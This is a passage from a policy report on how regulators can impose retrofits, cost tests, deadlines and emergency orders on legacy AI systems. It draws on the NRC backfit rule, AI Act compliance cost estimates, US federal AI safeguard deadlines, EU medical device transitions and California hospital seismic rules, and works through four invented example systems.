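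| Requirement | Feasible retrofit | Substitute if that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log of decisions | Record inputs, outputs and versions where data enters and leaves the system | Regular tests on a fixed set of past cases |
| Human oversight | A review step, with time and authority to overturn the result | Use the system only for low-stakes tasks |
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | A notice in the product | A notice from the deployer |
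| Mark synthetic content | A mark that the provider adds centrally to every output | Labels from the business that publishes the content |
| Refuse dangerous requests | Filters, with further training where needed | Filters at each business that runs a copy, and controls outside AI for private copies |
| Remove dangerous knowledge | Unlearning, with tests of whether the knowledge returns | Filters and access limits on a hosted model, and a new model trained without the knowledge |
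| Accuracy and fairness | Tests on recent cases, then retraining or new thresholds | Stop using the system for groups or tasks where it fails |
| Security | A software update | Disconnect the system from networks and restrict who can use it |
| Documentation of the current system | A new manual, risk assessment and test results | Tests and a description by the deployer or an outside expert |
| Records of past data and design choices | Reconstruction from surviving files, with clear labels | Disclosure of the gaps, and extra tests of the risks they might hide |

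## Testing whether a retrofit is worth its cost

A retrofit can be possible and still cost more than the harm it would prevent. US nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades, because safety standards change several times during a reactor's life. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a change it imposes on an existing plant a backfit. Its backfit rule is probably the most developed legal test of when an old installation has to meet a new requirement.

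### The nuclear backfit rule

The rule is section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations. *Backfitting*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines a backfit broadly. It can be a change to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organisation needed to run it. A new staff interpretation of an existing regulation also counts, so the NRC cannot avoid the test by reinterpreting a rule instead of writing a new one.

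Before imposing a backfit, the NRC must normally find that it would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the plant. Its analysis can cover the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, installation and running costs, downtime, and any danger from added complexity. It can also consider the plant's age and the NRC's own staff time.

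A cheap change with a tiny benefit could pass the cost comparison but still fail the test, because the benefit must also be substantial. This requirement protects owners from having to install and test a stream of small changes.

NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* describe exceptions in which cost does not matter. The NRC may order any change a plant needs to comply with its licence or existing rules, and it must order any change needed for "adequate protection" of the public. It may also redefine what level of protection is adequate. It must document its reasons in each case.

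The NRC's decisions on vents after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 illustrate both the test and the exception. Operators at Fukushima struggled to release pressure from the damaged reactors. The United States had 31 reactors with similar types of containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material.

| Requirement | Staff's cost estimate per reactor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable vent to help prevent core damage | Not part of the test | Ordered in March 2012 as necessary for adequate protection |
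| A vent that still works after the core has melted | About $2 million | Ordered in June 2013 as a justified improvement |
| The same vent with a filter to trap radioactive particles | About $15 million | Not required |

SECY-12-0157, a November 2012 paper by the NRC's staff, found that the benefits that could be expressed in dollars did not cover the cost of either upgrade. The staff recommended the filter anyway, largely because the containment is the last barrier between a melted core and the public. The commissioners accepted that kind of argument for the other upgrade, which cost about $62 million across the 31 reactors, but not for the filter, which cost about $465 million. They ended work on a filter requirement in 2015. The dollar estimates narrowed the disagreement, but the commissioners still had to decide how much an unmeasured benefit was worth.

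The adequate-protection exception can be challenged. In another rule prompted by Fukushima, the NRC proposed requiring plants to be able to assess radiation doses from several sources at once. According to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*, a commenter objected that the agency had not shown why adequate protection required this and therefore had to do a full backfit analysis. The NRC removed the requirements from the rule.

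### Changes to the rule in 2025 and 2026

The backfit rule may soon change. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes after a reactor's construction has begun. The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Its new thresholds concern reactors that rely on a certified design or a manufacturing licence under two newer parts of the regulations. The NRC licensed nearly all of today's operating reactors under an older part, so these thresholds would affect few of them.

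A second proposal, from September 2026, is more likely to affect section 50.109. According to Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, one of the proposal's aims is to update how the NRC sets new requirements for existing facilities, which the backfit rule covers. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version of the July proposal and 31 March 2027 for the September one.

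The existing test apparently still applied in early December 2026. Section 50.109 was last amended in July 2024. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants reuse government test data. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, the agency called this the first major change to its reactor regulations since the president's order.

### A cost test for AI systems

An AI regulator can estimate the benefit of a retrofit from the yearly harm it has already calculated for its ranking:

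benefit = yearly harm × effectiveness × remaining service life.

Effectiveness here is the share of the system's total harm that the retrofit prevents, after allowing for copies that never receive it and users who switch it off. The next table continues the invented example of four legacy systems, with an assumed effectiveness of 0.5 for every retrofit and no discounting of future harm.

| System | Yearly harm | Remaining service life | Benefit | Cost of retrofit | Benefit ÷ cost |
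|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alert | €1.0m | 6 years | €3.0m | €1.5m | 2.0 |
| Hiring ranker | €0.8m | 4 years | €1.6m | €1.0m | 1.6 |
| Fraud flag | €3.6m | 1 year | €1.8m | €2.0m | 0.9 |
| Shop chatbot | €0.05m | 3 years | €0.075m | €0.2m | 0.4 |

The hospital alert ranks first. The fraud flag does the most harm each year but ranks third, because the benefits agency plans to retire it in a year and a retrofit would have little time to prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

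This result depends on the agency retiring the fraud flag on schedule. The retrofit breaks even after about 13 months, so a six-week delay would make it worthwhile. If the exemption keeps the fraud flag running for three years, much as exemptions kept old coal boilers in use, the benefit rises to €5.4 million and the benefit-cost ratio to 2.7, and the fraud flag ranks first.

An owner who wants to avoid a retrofit has a reason to announce that the system will be retired early. The regulator should ask for evidence, such as a signed contract for the replacement. If the evidence is weak, the regulator should estimate the retirement date from the service life of similar systems instead of using the owner's forecast.

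A system with a short remaining life may also justify a cheaper safeguard. The backfit rule lets the NRC consider whether a change is interim or final, and an AI regulator could do the same. Suppose a year of extra human review would cost the benefits agency €0.3 million and prevent 20% of the harm. The benefit would be €0.72 million, or 2.4 times the cost, even though the full retrofit fails the test.

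It is also important to test each part of a retrofit separately, as the NRC did with the vent and the filter. The hospital alert's retrofit might combine new alarm thresholds, which cost €0.5 million and prevent 40% of the harm, with a retrained model, which costs another €1.0 million and raises the total to 50%. The package has a benefit-cost ratio of 2.0. The thresholds alone have a ratio of 4.8, while the retraining adds only €0.6 million of benefit for €1.0 million. The hospital should change the thresholds and spend the other €1.0 million elsewhere.

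### How far to trust the ratio

The ratio is no more reliable than the estimates behind it. Given the earlier ranges for yearly harm, the hospital alert's ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 8.0, so its retrofit at least breaks even across the whole range. The fraud flag's ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8, so a central estimate of 0.9, just below break-even, is weak grounds for rejecting its retrofit.

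The price a regulator puts on harm can affect the result as much as the facts do. In 2022 the NRC raised the value it places on avoiding one person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, from $2,000 to $5,200. If a backfit's only benefit was avoided doses, this change alone would have raised its benefit-to-cost ratio from, for example, 0.5 to 1.3. AI regulators have no agreed price for a wrongful fraud accusation, so their ratios could vary just as widely.

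Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are, so it makes safeguards look less worthwhile when their benefits take years to arrive. The NRC expects its July 2026 proposal to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion, but only $802 million when it discounts the savings at 7% a year. The same rate would cut the hospital alert's ratio from 2.0 to about 1.6 and the hiring ranker's from 1.6 to about 1.4, leaving their order unchanged. There is a good argument against discounting injuries as steeply as money, since a patient harmed in 2032 suffers as much as one harmed in 2027.

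A ratio above 1 also doesn't show which system to deal with first. If one ministry pays for all the retrofits from a fixed budget, choosing the highest ratios usually gets the most from the money. But if each company pays for its own, the hospital alert and the hiring ranker should both get their retrofits, and the main constraint is the regulator's staff time. Suppose supervising the hospital's retrofit takes 60 inspector-days and the hiring ranker's takes 15. The net benefit is €25,000 per inspector-day for the hospital and €40,000 for the hiring ranker, so the hiring ranker should come first.

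### When one fix serves many users

The backfit rule compares benefit and cost for each plant, which makes sense because engineers have to install every vent separately. It would give bad results for AI systems that share a model.

In the earlier example, a fault in one general-purpose model caused €0.1 million of harm a year through each of 50 hiring tools. Suppose the tools will stay in use for two more years and a fix would prevent half the harm. The benefit is then €0.1 million per tool, or €5 million in total.

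| Who makes the fix | Cost | Total cost | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor builds its own | €0.2m per tool | €10m | 0.5 |
| The model's provider fixes the model | €3m once | €3m | 1.7 |
| The provider fixes the model and each vendor retests its tool | €3m once and €20,000 per tool | €4m | 1.25 |

A regulator that assessed each tool separately would reject all 50 retrofits, even though a central fix is worthwhile. It would make the same mistake if it charged the provider's whole €3 million to the first vendor it examined. The regulator should add up the benefits for everyone who uses the model and compare the total with the cost of fixing it.

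The last row of the table is the most realistic. A provider that announces a fix will usually count only its own costs, but vendors also need to check that their products still work. This retesting becomes a larger share of the cost as the number of products grows. Retesting 300 such tools would cost €6 million, twice as much as the fix, although the benefit would also be six times larger.

All fifty vendors might benefit from the fix, but none of them can order it. If the model's provider pays for it and the job applicants get the benefit, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.25 gives the provider no commercial reason to act. A regulator's order is most useful in such cases.

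### What compliance with the AI Act costs

The European Commission published its main cost estimates in April 2021, in the impact assessment for its original proposal. The assessment assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000. The figures came from a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study also gives higher estimates for companies that start with none of the required measures.

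| Cost | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one system | €6,000 to €7,000 | Provider |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000 to €7,500 | Provider |
| Human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year | Deployer |
| Meeting every requirement for one system, starting from nothing | €29,277 | Mostly the provider |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | Provider, once for all its systems |

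In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, drew much more alarming conclusions from the same study. It calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system, which would cut its profits by 40%. It put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years.

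Most of the gap comes from the quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. The top estimate for setting one up and maintaining it for a year is €401,400. CEPS researchers replied in September 2021 that many companies already have such a system. They also objected that the figure of €29,277, or 17% of an average system's cost, applies only to high-risk systems whose providers start from nothing, not to all AI spending. They were right about this, but the critics raised a valid concern about small firms. A provider with 20 high-risk systems can spread €330,000 over them, at €16,500 each, while a start-up with one product has to recover the whole sum from that product.

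Neither side estimated the cost of a retrofit. The study estimated the cost of building compliance into a new system, whereas the vendor of a legacy system may have to retrain the model, reconstruct lost records and retest everything connected to it. The estimates also predate the technical standards and the shift to building most products on general-purpose models.

The €8,000 figure for human oversight looks especially low for systems that make many decisions. At €30 an hour, it pays for about 270 hours of work a year. In the hiring ranker example, reviewing only the borderline applicants would take 1,500 hours a year and cost €45,000, and reviewing every applicant would cost €300,000.

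Even so, the estimates suggest that the cost of paperwork is rarely a good reason to leave a harmful system alone. Suppose the hospital alert's vendor had to set up a quality management system at the highest estimated price, maintain it for six years and spend €29,277 on the alert itself. The total would be about €790,000, compared with a benefit of €3.0 million if the retrofit prevented half the harm. The cost of engineering and staff time could still make the retrofit fail the test, and a regulator has to get those figures case by case. It should ask for invoices from similar work, because a company that wants to avoid a retrofit has an incentive to overestimate the cost.

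### Whether basic rights should wait for a cost test

Many people would object to applying this test to basic rights. If a hiring tool discriminates against women, the vendor should have to fix it, even if the repair costs €2 million and prevents only €1.8 million of harm. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that they normally override calculations of the general good. A cost test also favours companies that have made their systems hard to repair, because a more expensive repair is more likely to fail the test.

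European law partly supports the objection. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an employer cannot justify indirect sex discrimination solely by the cost of ending it. Discrimination law applies to a hiring tool whether or not the AI Act exempts it.

The usual reply is that protecting rights costs money too. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein argued in *The Cost of Rights* (1999) that every legal right depends on public spending, such as on courts and police, so governments must decide how much protection to pay for. The reply is strongest for public services. If a public hospital has to spend €1.5 million on fixing software that wrongly delays some patients' treatment, it cannot spend that money on nurses, who might have protected more patients.

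The reply is much weaker for a private company. A limited public budget explains why an inspector may reach one discriminatory hiring tool this year and another next year, but it doesn't justify letting either vendor go on discriminating once the inspector has found the fault. The vendor can pay for repairs out of its profits or by raising its prices, and if it can't afford to sell a lawful product, it can withdraw it.

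### A floor of adequate protection

The backfit rule combines the two positions by requiring adequate protection regardless of cost and applying the cost test only to improvements beyond that. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the NRC's first version, from 1985, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because its unclear wording could have let the agency weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to keep costs out of that decision, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

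Cost still has a limited role below the floor. If there are several ways to reach adequate protection, the plant's owner can ordinarily choose the cheapest, and if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may take cost into account. But the owner cannot argue that adequate protection itself is too expensive.

An AI regulator could apply the same approach to each legacy system in three steps:

1. If the system breaks a law that already applies to it, the company must correct or withdraw it, whatever the cost.
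2. If the system is lawful but falls below a minimum level of protection, the company must reach that level by any effective means it likes, or withdraw the system.
3. If the system is above that level, the company must add a further safeguard only if the gain is substantial and worth the cost.

If an inspector finds that the fraud flag picks out foreign-born claimants at three times the rate their actual fraud would explain, the ratio of 0.9 no longer matters. The benefits agency could pay €2.0 million for the full retrofit, remove the variables that cause the disparity, or go back to choosing cases at random until the replacement is ready. The agency may choose random selection if it costs the least and ends the discrimination. If the hiring ranker shows no such fault, it would still go through the ordinary cost test.

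The hard part is deciding where to set the floor. The backfit rule gives no number for adequate protection, so the NRC has to decide case by case. If an AI regulator set the floor too high, almost every safeguard would count as essential and the cost test would rarely apply, but a floor set too low would let a company defend serious harm by pointing to an expensive repair. For medical systems, a sensible minimum is that patients should be no worse off than if the hospital switched the system off. For general-purpose models that could help someone build a biological weapon, the floor could be a set of required filters and access limits, since the yearly-harm formula is of little use for these models.

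The AI Act exempts old private high-risk systems from everything except its bans. It does not require them to add even a safeguard that would cost €10,000 and prevent €1 million of harm. A cost test would still exempt many old systems from expensive changes, but it would require changes that are plainly worthwhile.

A lawmaker who adopted such a test would also have to decide who does the calculation. The backfit rule gives the job to the NRC, and plants can keep running while the agency works on it. For the hospital alert, each year of analysis would allow about €0.5 million of harm that the retrofit could have prevented. AI providers and deployers hold most of the data on failures and costs, so it would be faster to require the safeguard by default and let a company show that the safeguard isn't worth its cost, using the regulator's price for each kind of harm.

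## Setting deadlines, waivers and emergency measures

A retrofit that passes the cost test still needs a deadline. The regulator also has to decide how the system may run until then, who can have more time, and what to do if the system proves dangerous before the deadline. Governments have set such deadlines for federal AI in the United States, medical devices in Europe and hospital buildings in California, but did not keep to the original date in any of these cases.

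### Comply or stop: AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, OMB gave federal agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards in place for every high-impact use of AI. Its memorandum, M-25-21, requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency that had not met these requirements by 3 April 2026 had to "safely discontinue" the use. A scoring tool from 2019 had to meet the same standard as a new one.

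An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, but the agency should still apply the safeguards "where practicable". The National Archives grants waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

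An earlier deadline had achieved little. The Biden administration had told agencies to adopt similar safeguards by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), agencies had identified 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety, and 206 of them (91%) received extensions of up to a year. OMB considered why each agency was late, how it would reduce the risk in the meantime, and which services would suffer if the AI went offline. Those were sensible criteria, but a deadline puts little pressure on agencies if nine in ten systems can miss it. The longest extensions would have ended in December 2025, but by then M-25-21 had replaced the earlier memorandum and given agencies another four months.

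M-25-21 has no such extensions, and agencies' readiness in April 2026 was mixed. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

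Some agencies reclassified their systems instead of changing them. The Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot were not high-impact after all, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant rarely decides anything about a person's rights. But reporters found only one waiver, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. A waiver covers specific safeguards and must be recertified every year, whereas reclassifying a system removes every safeguard requirement and needs no renewal, so a busy agency has good reason to prefer it.

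Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a licence-plate tool in operation since September 2025. The department moved it back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it, and deleted its safeguard entries without explanation. It also removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers and deleted the safeguards it had listed. But it retired the "Hurricane Score", which immigration officers had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond. The department did not say whether the deadline prompted this, but the score is the kind of old system that a comply-or-stop rule should catch.

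The rule has since become easier to avoid. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision. In September, Homeland Security let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its own AI policy, including prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification should still apply to the minimum safeguards.

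### Later dates for lower risk: EU medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Devices certified under the older rules could stay on the market until May 2024 at the latest, whatever their risk. To stay longer, most needed a new certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess products.

The EU extended its certification deadline for medical devices in March 2023 because too few assessments were being done and many manufacturers, especially small ones, were not ready, according to the recitals reproduced by EU Monitor. Health professionals had also warned of imminent shortages. At the rate notified bodies were issuing certificates in early 2023, the work would have taken until December 2027, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo (2023).

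The extension also staggered the deadlines by risk. The highest-risk devices and most implants now have until 31 December 2027, and most others have until 31 December 2028, according to a table in *Important notification* (2023) from Romania's medicines agency, ANMDMR. EUbusiness gives syringes and reusable surgical instruments as examples of the lower-risk group.

Manufacturers could use the extra time to keep selling a device only if they met certain conditions. DLA Piper's *Extended transition period gives medical device industry extra time to comply* (2023) explains that a manufacturer had to apply for assessment by 26 May 2024, the original deadline, and then had until September to sign an agreement with a notified body. The device must not change significantly in design or purpose, or present an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer that did nothing therefore had to stop selling its device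 in 2024.

This is a much better extension than the American one, but it has weaknesses. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices have the least time, even though their devices need the most thorough assessment. The EU also abolished the final date for selling devices already in the supply chain, which reduced waste but lets old stock circulate indefinitely. Manufacturers that had paid for new certificates by 2024 saw slower competitors get up to four and a half more years. Team-NB's *Where can I find the requirements for legacy devices* notes that the EU changed the timetable for diagnostic tests in 2024 as well, so companies may reasonably expect further changes to deadlines.

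### A long deadline that slipped: California's hospitals

After a hospital collapsed in the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, California required new hospitals to withstand earthquakes but exempted existing ones. It ended that exemption after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Existing buildings had until 2008 to be able to withstand a major earthquake without collapsing, and until 2030 to be able to keep operating after one. A building that missed either deadline would have to stop providing acute care.

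The 2008 deadline moved to 2013 and then 2020, and some hospitals got until 2025. The table shows how many hospitals still had at least one building below each standard. The figures come from CalMatters' *How many hospitals are not ready for a major earthquake?*, KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* and World Journal's *灣區醫院重建 接軌抗震新標準*, a Chinese-language report from June 2026.

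| Date | Below the standard for staying upright | Below the 2030 standard |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 23 of 414 hospitals (6%) | 258 of 414 hospitals (62%) |
| Late 2024 | About 20 of 410 hospitals (5%) | 251 of 410 hospitals (61%), with 674 buildings |
| 2025 | No figure | 45% of hospitals |

The fall from 61% to 45% in about a year is surprisingly fast for construction work, so part of it may come from a different way of counting. Even at 45%, many hospitals have only three years left.

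As early as 2007, the research organisation RAND projected that nearly half of some 900 hospital buildings would miss the 2030 deadline, according to Insurance Journal's *Calif. hospitals may not meet earthquake safety standards* (2007). In a later study that the hospital association paid for, RAND estimated the average retrofit cost at more than $92 million per building. Nurses' unions reply that hospitals have had 30 years and that most can afford the work. Both sides have a point, but the main problem is that the penalty is not credible, because hospitals know California cannot close half of them.

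The programme has still done a lot of good. By 2022, 14 years after the original deadline, 94% of hospitals had met the standard for staying upright.

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let every hospital apply for up to five more years. He signed a narrower one for small, rural and financially distressed hospitals. HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Plan, and AB 869 Delays Beyond 2030 Deadline* (2025), from the state's hospital regulator, sets out the terms:

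- The hospital had to submit a plan for every building by 1 January 2026, with ten critical milestones.
- It can get up to three extra years, and up to two more for causes beyond its control, but it cannot apply for those two before 2030.
- Each missed critical milestone or construction deadline brings a fine of $5,000 a day.
- A hospital that falls behind gets no building permits except for earthquake work, maintenance and emergency repairs.

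The fine comes to about $1.8 million a year. If a hospital can borrow at 5%, putting off a $92 million retrofit for a year saves it $4.6 million, so the fine alone would not make it hurry. The fine works better for smaller projects. Alameda Hospital, near San Francisco, is spending about $25 million on its retrofit, and delaying a project of that size for a year would save only $1.25 million, less than the fine. For a large hospital, the permit freeze probably matters more than the fine because it blocks profitable expansion.

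California has also refused extra time for the most dangerous buildings. A separate law lets Children's Hospital Los Angeles apply for a three-year extension, but excludes buildings at risk of collapse, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

### Choosing the dates and conditions

These schedules failed in different ways, and most of the failures were visible early.

| Design | Case | What went wrong | Early sign |
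|---|---|---|---|
| Comply or stop on one date | US federal AI, 2026 | Some agencies relabelled systems or published nothing | High-risk labels disappear as the date approaches |
| Extensions on request | US federal AI, 2024 | 91% of the affected uses got one | Many agencies report the same missing safeguard |
| One date, with outside assessment | EU medical devices, 2024 | Assessors could not keep up | Too few certificates a month |
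| A distant date, with closure as the penalty | California hospitals | Owners waited and the state gave way | Projections of a shortfall, and few building permits |

A regulator can check early whether a deadline is realistic by dividing the number of systems left by the number finished each month, then comparing the result with the months remaining. Suppose 200 legacy systems have to comply within two years, and 30 have done so after six months. At five a month, the other 170 would take 34 months, but only 18 months remain, so about 80 systems would miss the deadline. This estimate is probably optimistic, because owners tend to do the easy systems first.

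A fixed date lets companies plan, but it can arrive before the standards or assessors they need. A date tied to the publication of standards avoids this, but companies help to write those standards, and the ones with old systems would gain from delay. It is probably best to set different dates for different duties. Logging, incident reports and human review need no technical standard, so they can have a fixed date. Duties that depend on a standard could start a year after it is published, with a final date in case it never is.

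Fixing the riskiest systems first protects people sooner, while fixing the easiest first produces quick results but leaves the worst systems until last. A regulator can get both benefits by setting deadlines for individual safeguards as well as for whole systems. Every high-ranked system would get its easy safeguards within weeks, and the expensive ones would follow, starting with the riskiest systems.

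Interim conditions matter most when the deadline is far away, and limits on what a system may do are better than warnings. California hospitals that fall short of seismic standards must display signs rating the building's structure and equipment, according to HCAI's *Hospital Seismic Safety*. The ratings help local officials plan for an earthquake, but a patient in an ambulance can do little with them. Similarly, a notice that a hiring tool lacks safeguards does little for an applicant who needs the job.

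Human review is the most obvious interim limit, but it needs staff. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture considered human review unworkable after staff reductions. A regulator should therefore limit the number of AI decisions to what the reviewers can handle.

Extensions should depend on work already done. Signed contracts, completed tests and working logs are harder to fake than applications or plans, which are weak proof of progress because a company can submit poor ones. California's 2011 extension for hospitals also considered the building's structure and what the community would lose if the hospital closed, according to HCAI's *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*. Those are good reasons to give a hospital more time, but they don't show that it will use the time well.

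Relabelling a system as low-risk should require at least as much evidence as getting a waiver. The owner should have to publish its reasons and keep the existing safeguards until the regulator has had a chance to object.

### When an exempt system proves dangerous

Suppose an inspector learns in 2029 that a private hospital's exempt alert system misses far more emergencies than expected. The inspector should first check whether the exemption still holds, since a significant design change would have ended it. If it does, it is doubtful whether the AI Act gives the inspector any power to act.

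Articles 79 and 82 of the Act look useful. Article 79 lets national authorities order that a risky system be corrected, withdrawn or recalled if it breaks the Act's rules. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, which sounds close to the hospital's case. However, an order under Article 82 imposes a duty on an operator, and Article 111(2) exempts the vendor from everything in the Act except the bans, so the vendor could argue that the order has no legal basis.

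The regulator could reply that the exemption protects companies from redesigning old products, and that the legislature cannot have meant to protect dangerous ones from emergency orders. A court might agree, but the wording favours the vendor.

The result would be perverse, because an authority could require an old shop chatbot to tell customers it is a machine but might be unable to order repairs to an alert system that misses dying patients.

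Medical device law avoids this problem. Legacy devices can stay on the market without a new certificate, but the Medical Device Regulation's rules on incident reports and market surveillance still apply to them, and authorities can restrict or recall one that presents an unacceptable risk. Since the hospital alert is probably a medical device, the inspector should pass the case to the medical device authority. The AI Act should adopt the same arrangement, which would cost the owners of safe systems almost nothing.

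Other laws cover some of the remaining gap.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can restrict or ban the processing of personal data, regardless of when the AI system came onto the market. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. People then generally have a right to human intervention and to contest the result. So a bank's credit-scoring system can be exempt from the AI Act's human oversight requirements and still need a form of human oversight under the GDPR. The GDPR is less useful for errors unrelated to how a company handles personal data, such as a badly chosen alarm threshold.

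Under discrimination law, a rejected applicant can sue over a biased hiring tool even if the tool is exempt from the new safety requirements. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In its 1989 Danfoss judgment, the Court of Justice applied this rule to an opaque pay system in which women earned less on average, and the same reasoning fits an opaque ranking program well. But someone has to suspect the tool and bring a case, and most applicants never learn why an employer rejected them.

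Under product safety law, authorities can recall dangerous toys, machines and other products, including those that contain AI. These powers are strong when the risk is physical injury, but they do not help with a program that unfairly refuses loans.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so injured people can claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A copy of an old system that a hospital installs in 2027 may therefore fall under the new liability rules even though recital 39 keeps it exempt from the AI Act. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not the loss of a job. Compensation comes after the harm, although the prospect of paying it may persuade a vendor to act sooner.

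Courts can also end a public system directly. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government's use of SyRI, which combined personal data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court found that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The case did not involve an AI law, but the ruling came years after SyRI's legal basis was created in 2014.

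Switching a system off can be dangerous too. If nurses have organised their rounds around the alert, removing it overnight could lead them to miss more emergencies. An emergency order should normally start by narrowing the system's use and adding checks, and require withdrawal only once the hospital has something to fall back on. Immediate suspension is reasonable for a system that people can do without for a month, such as a hiring tool.

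### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Governments can act much faster against a model that runs on its provider's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were already in use. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, so the government was using a law written for another purpose.

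The speed of the case is impressive, especially compared with hospital deadlines that slipped by more than a decade. But the case also shows the danger of relying on a power without clear conditions. An executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's analysis, the government now has a licensing system in practice. The order also called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Other providers can learn little from the Anthropic case about what would trigger a withdrawal or how to end one.

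Italy's data protection authority handled a comparable case more openly. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. In April the authority published the changes it wanted, including clearer privacy information and age checks, and the service returned on 28 April. The suspension lasted ten days longer than Anthropic's, but OpenAI knew what it had to do. A good emergency power would work as quickly as the American one but require published reasons, conditions for return and an expiry date.

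### A schedule for the four example systems

The schedule gives dates for the four hypothetical systems from the ranking and assumes a law that lets the regulator set them. The AI Act does not give regulators this power, so an EU regulator would have to rely on the other laws in the table or on the owners' agreement. The regulator should also confirm in writing that it will not treat these safeguards as significant design changes.

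| System | Within one month | Later deadlines | Law that may already apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flag | Interim limits | Signed contract for the replacement by month 3, retirement by month 12 | Data protection and discrimination law |
| Hospital alert | Test how many failures staff catch, and add routine checks on high-risk patients | New alarm thresholds by month 4 | Medical device law |
| Hiring ranker | Start logging, and have a person review borderline applicants | Tests on recent applicants by month 3, full retrofit by month 6 | Discrimination and data protection law |
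| Shop chatbot | Check that it tells customers it is a machine | New review at month 12, or as soon as it gains access to customer accounts | Consumer law and the AI Act's transparency rule |

The fraud flag gets the strictest interim limits because it does the most harm and will be gone before a full retrofit could pay for itself. The agency would have to follow four rules until it retires the system:

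1. It may not stop or reduce a payment because of a flag alone.
2. It may investigate only as many flagged claims as its officers can review properly.
3. An officer can reject a flag as easily as accept it, without a manager's signature.
4. It reports wrongful flags every month for each group of claimants. If the system discriminates, the agency chooses cases at random instead.

Suppose the system flags 10,000 claims a year. At €30 an hour, the €0.3 million for extra review would pay for an hour on each claim. In the earlier example, the extra review prevented a fifth of the harm, or about 360 of the 1,800 wrongful flags that staff now miss. If the agency has officers for only 6,000 hours, it investigates only 6,000 of the flagged claims. Some fraud among the other 4,000 will escape, which does real harm, but less than accusing people whose files nobody has read.

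The contract date at month 3 guards against a retirement that never happens. Suppose the replacement is delayed until month 36, and a full retrofit takes six months to install and costs €2.0 million whenever it is ordered. If the regulator orders the retrofit at month 3, the retrofit prevents about €4.1 million of harm, ignoring the effect of the interim limits. If the regulator waits until the agency misses its retirement date at month 12, the retrofit prevents €2.7 million.

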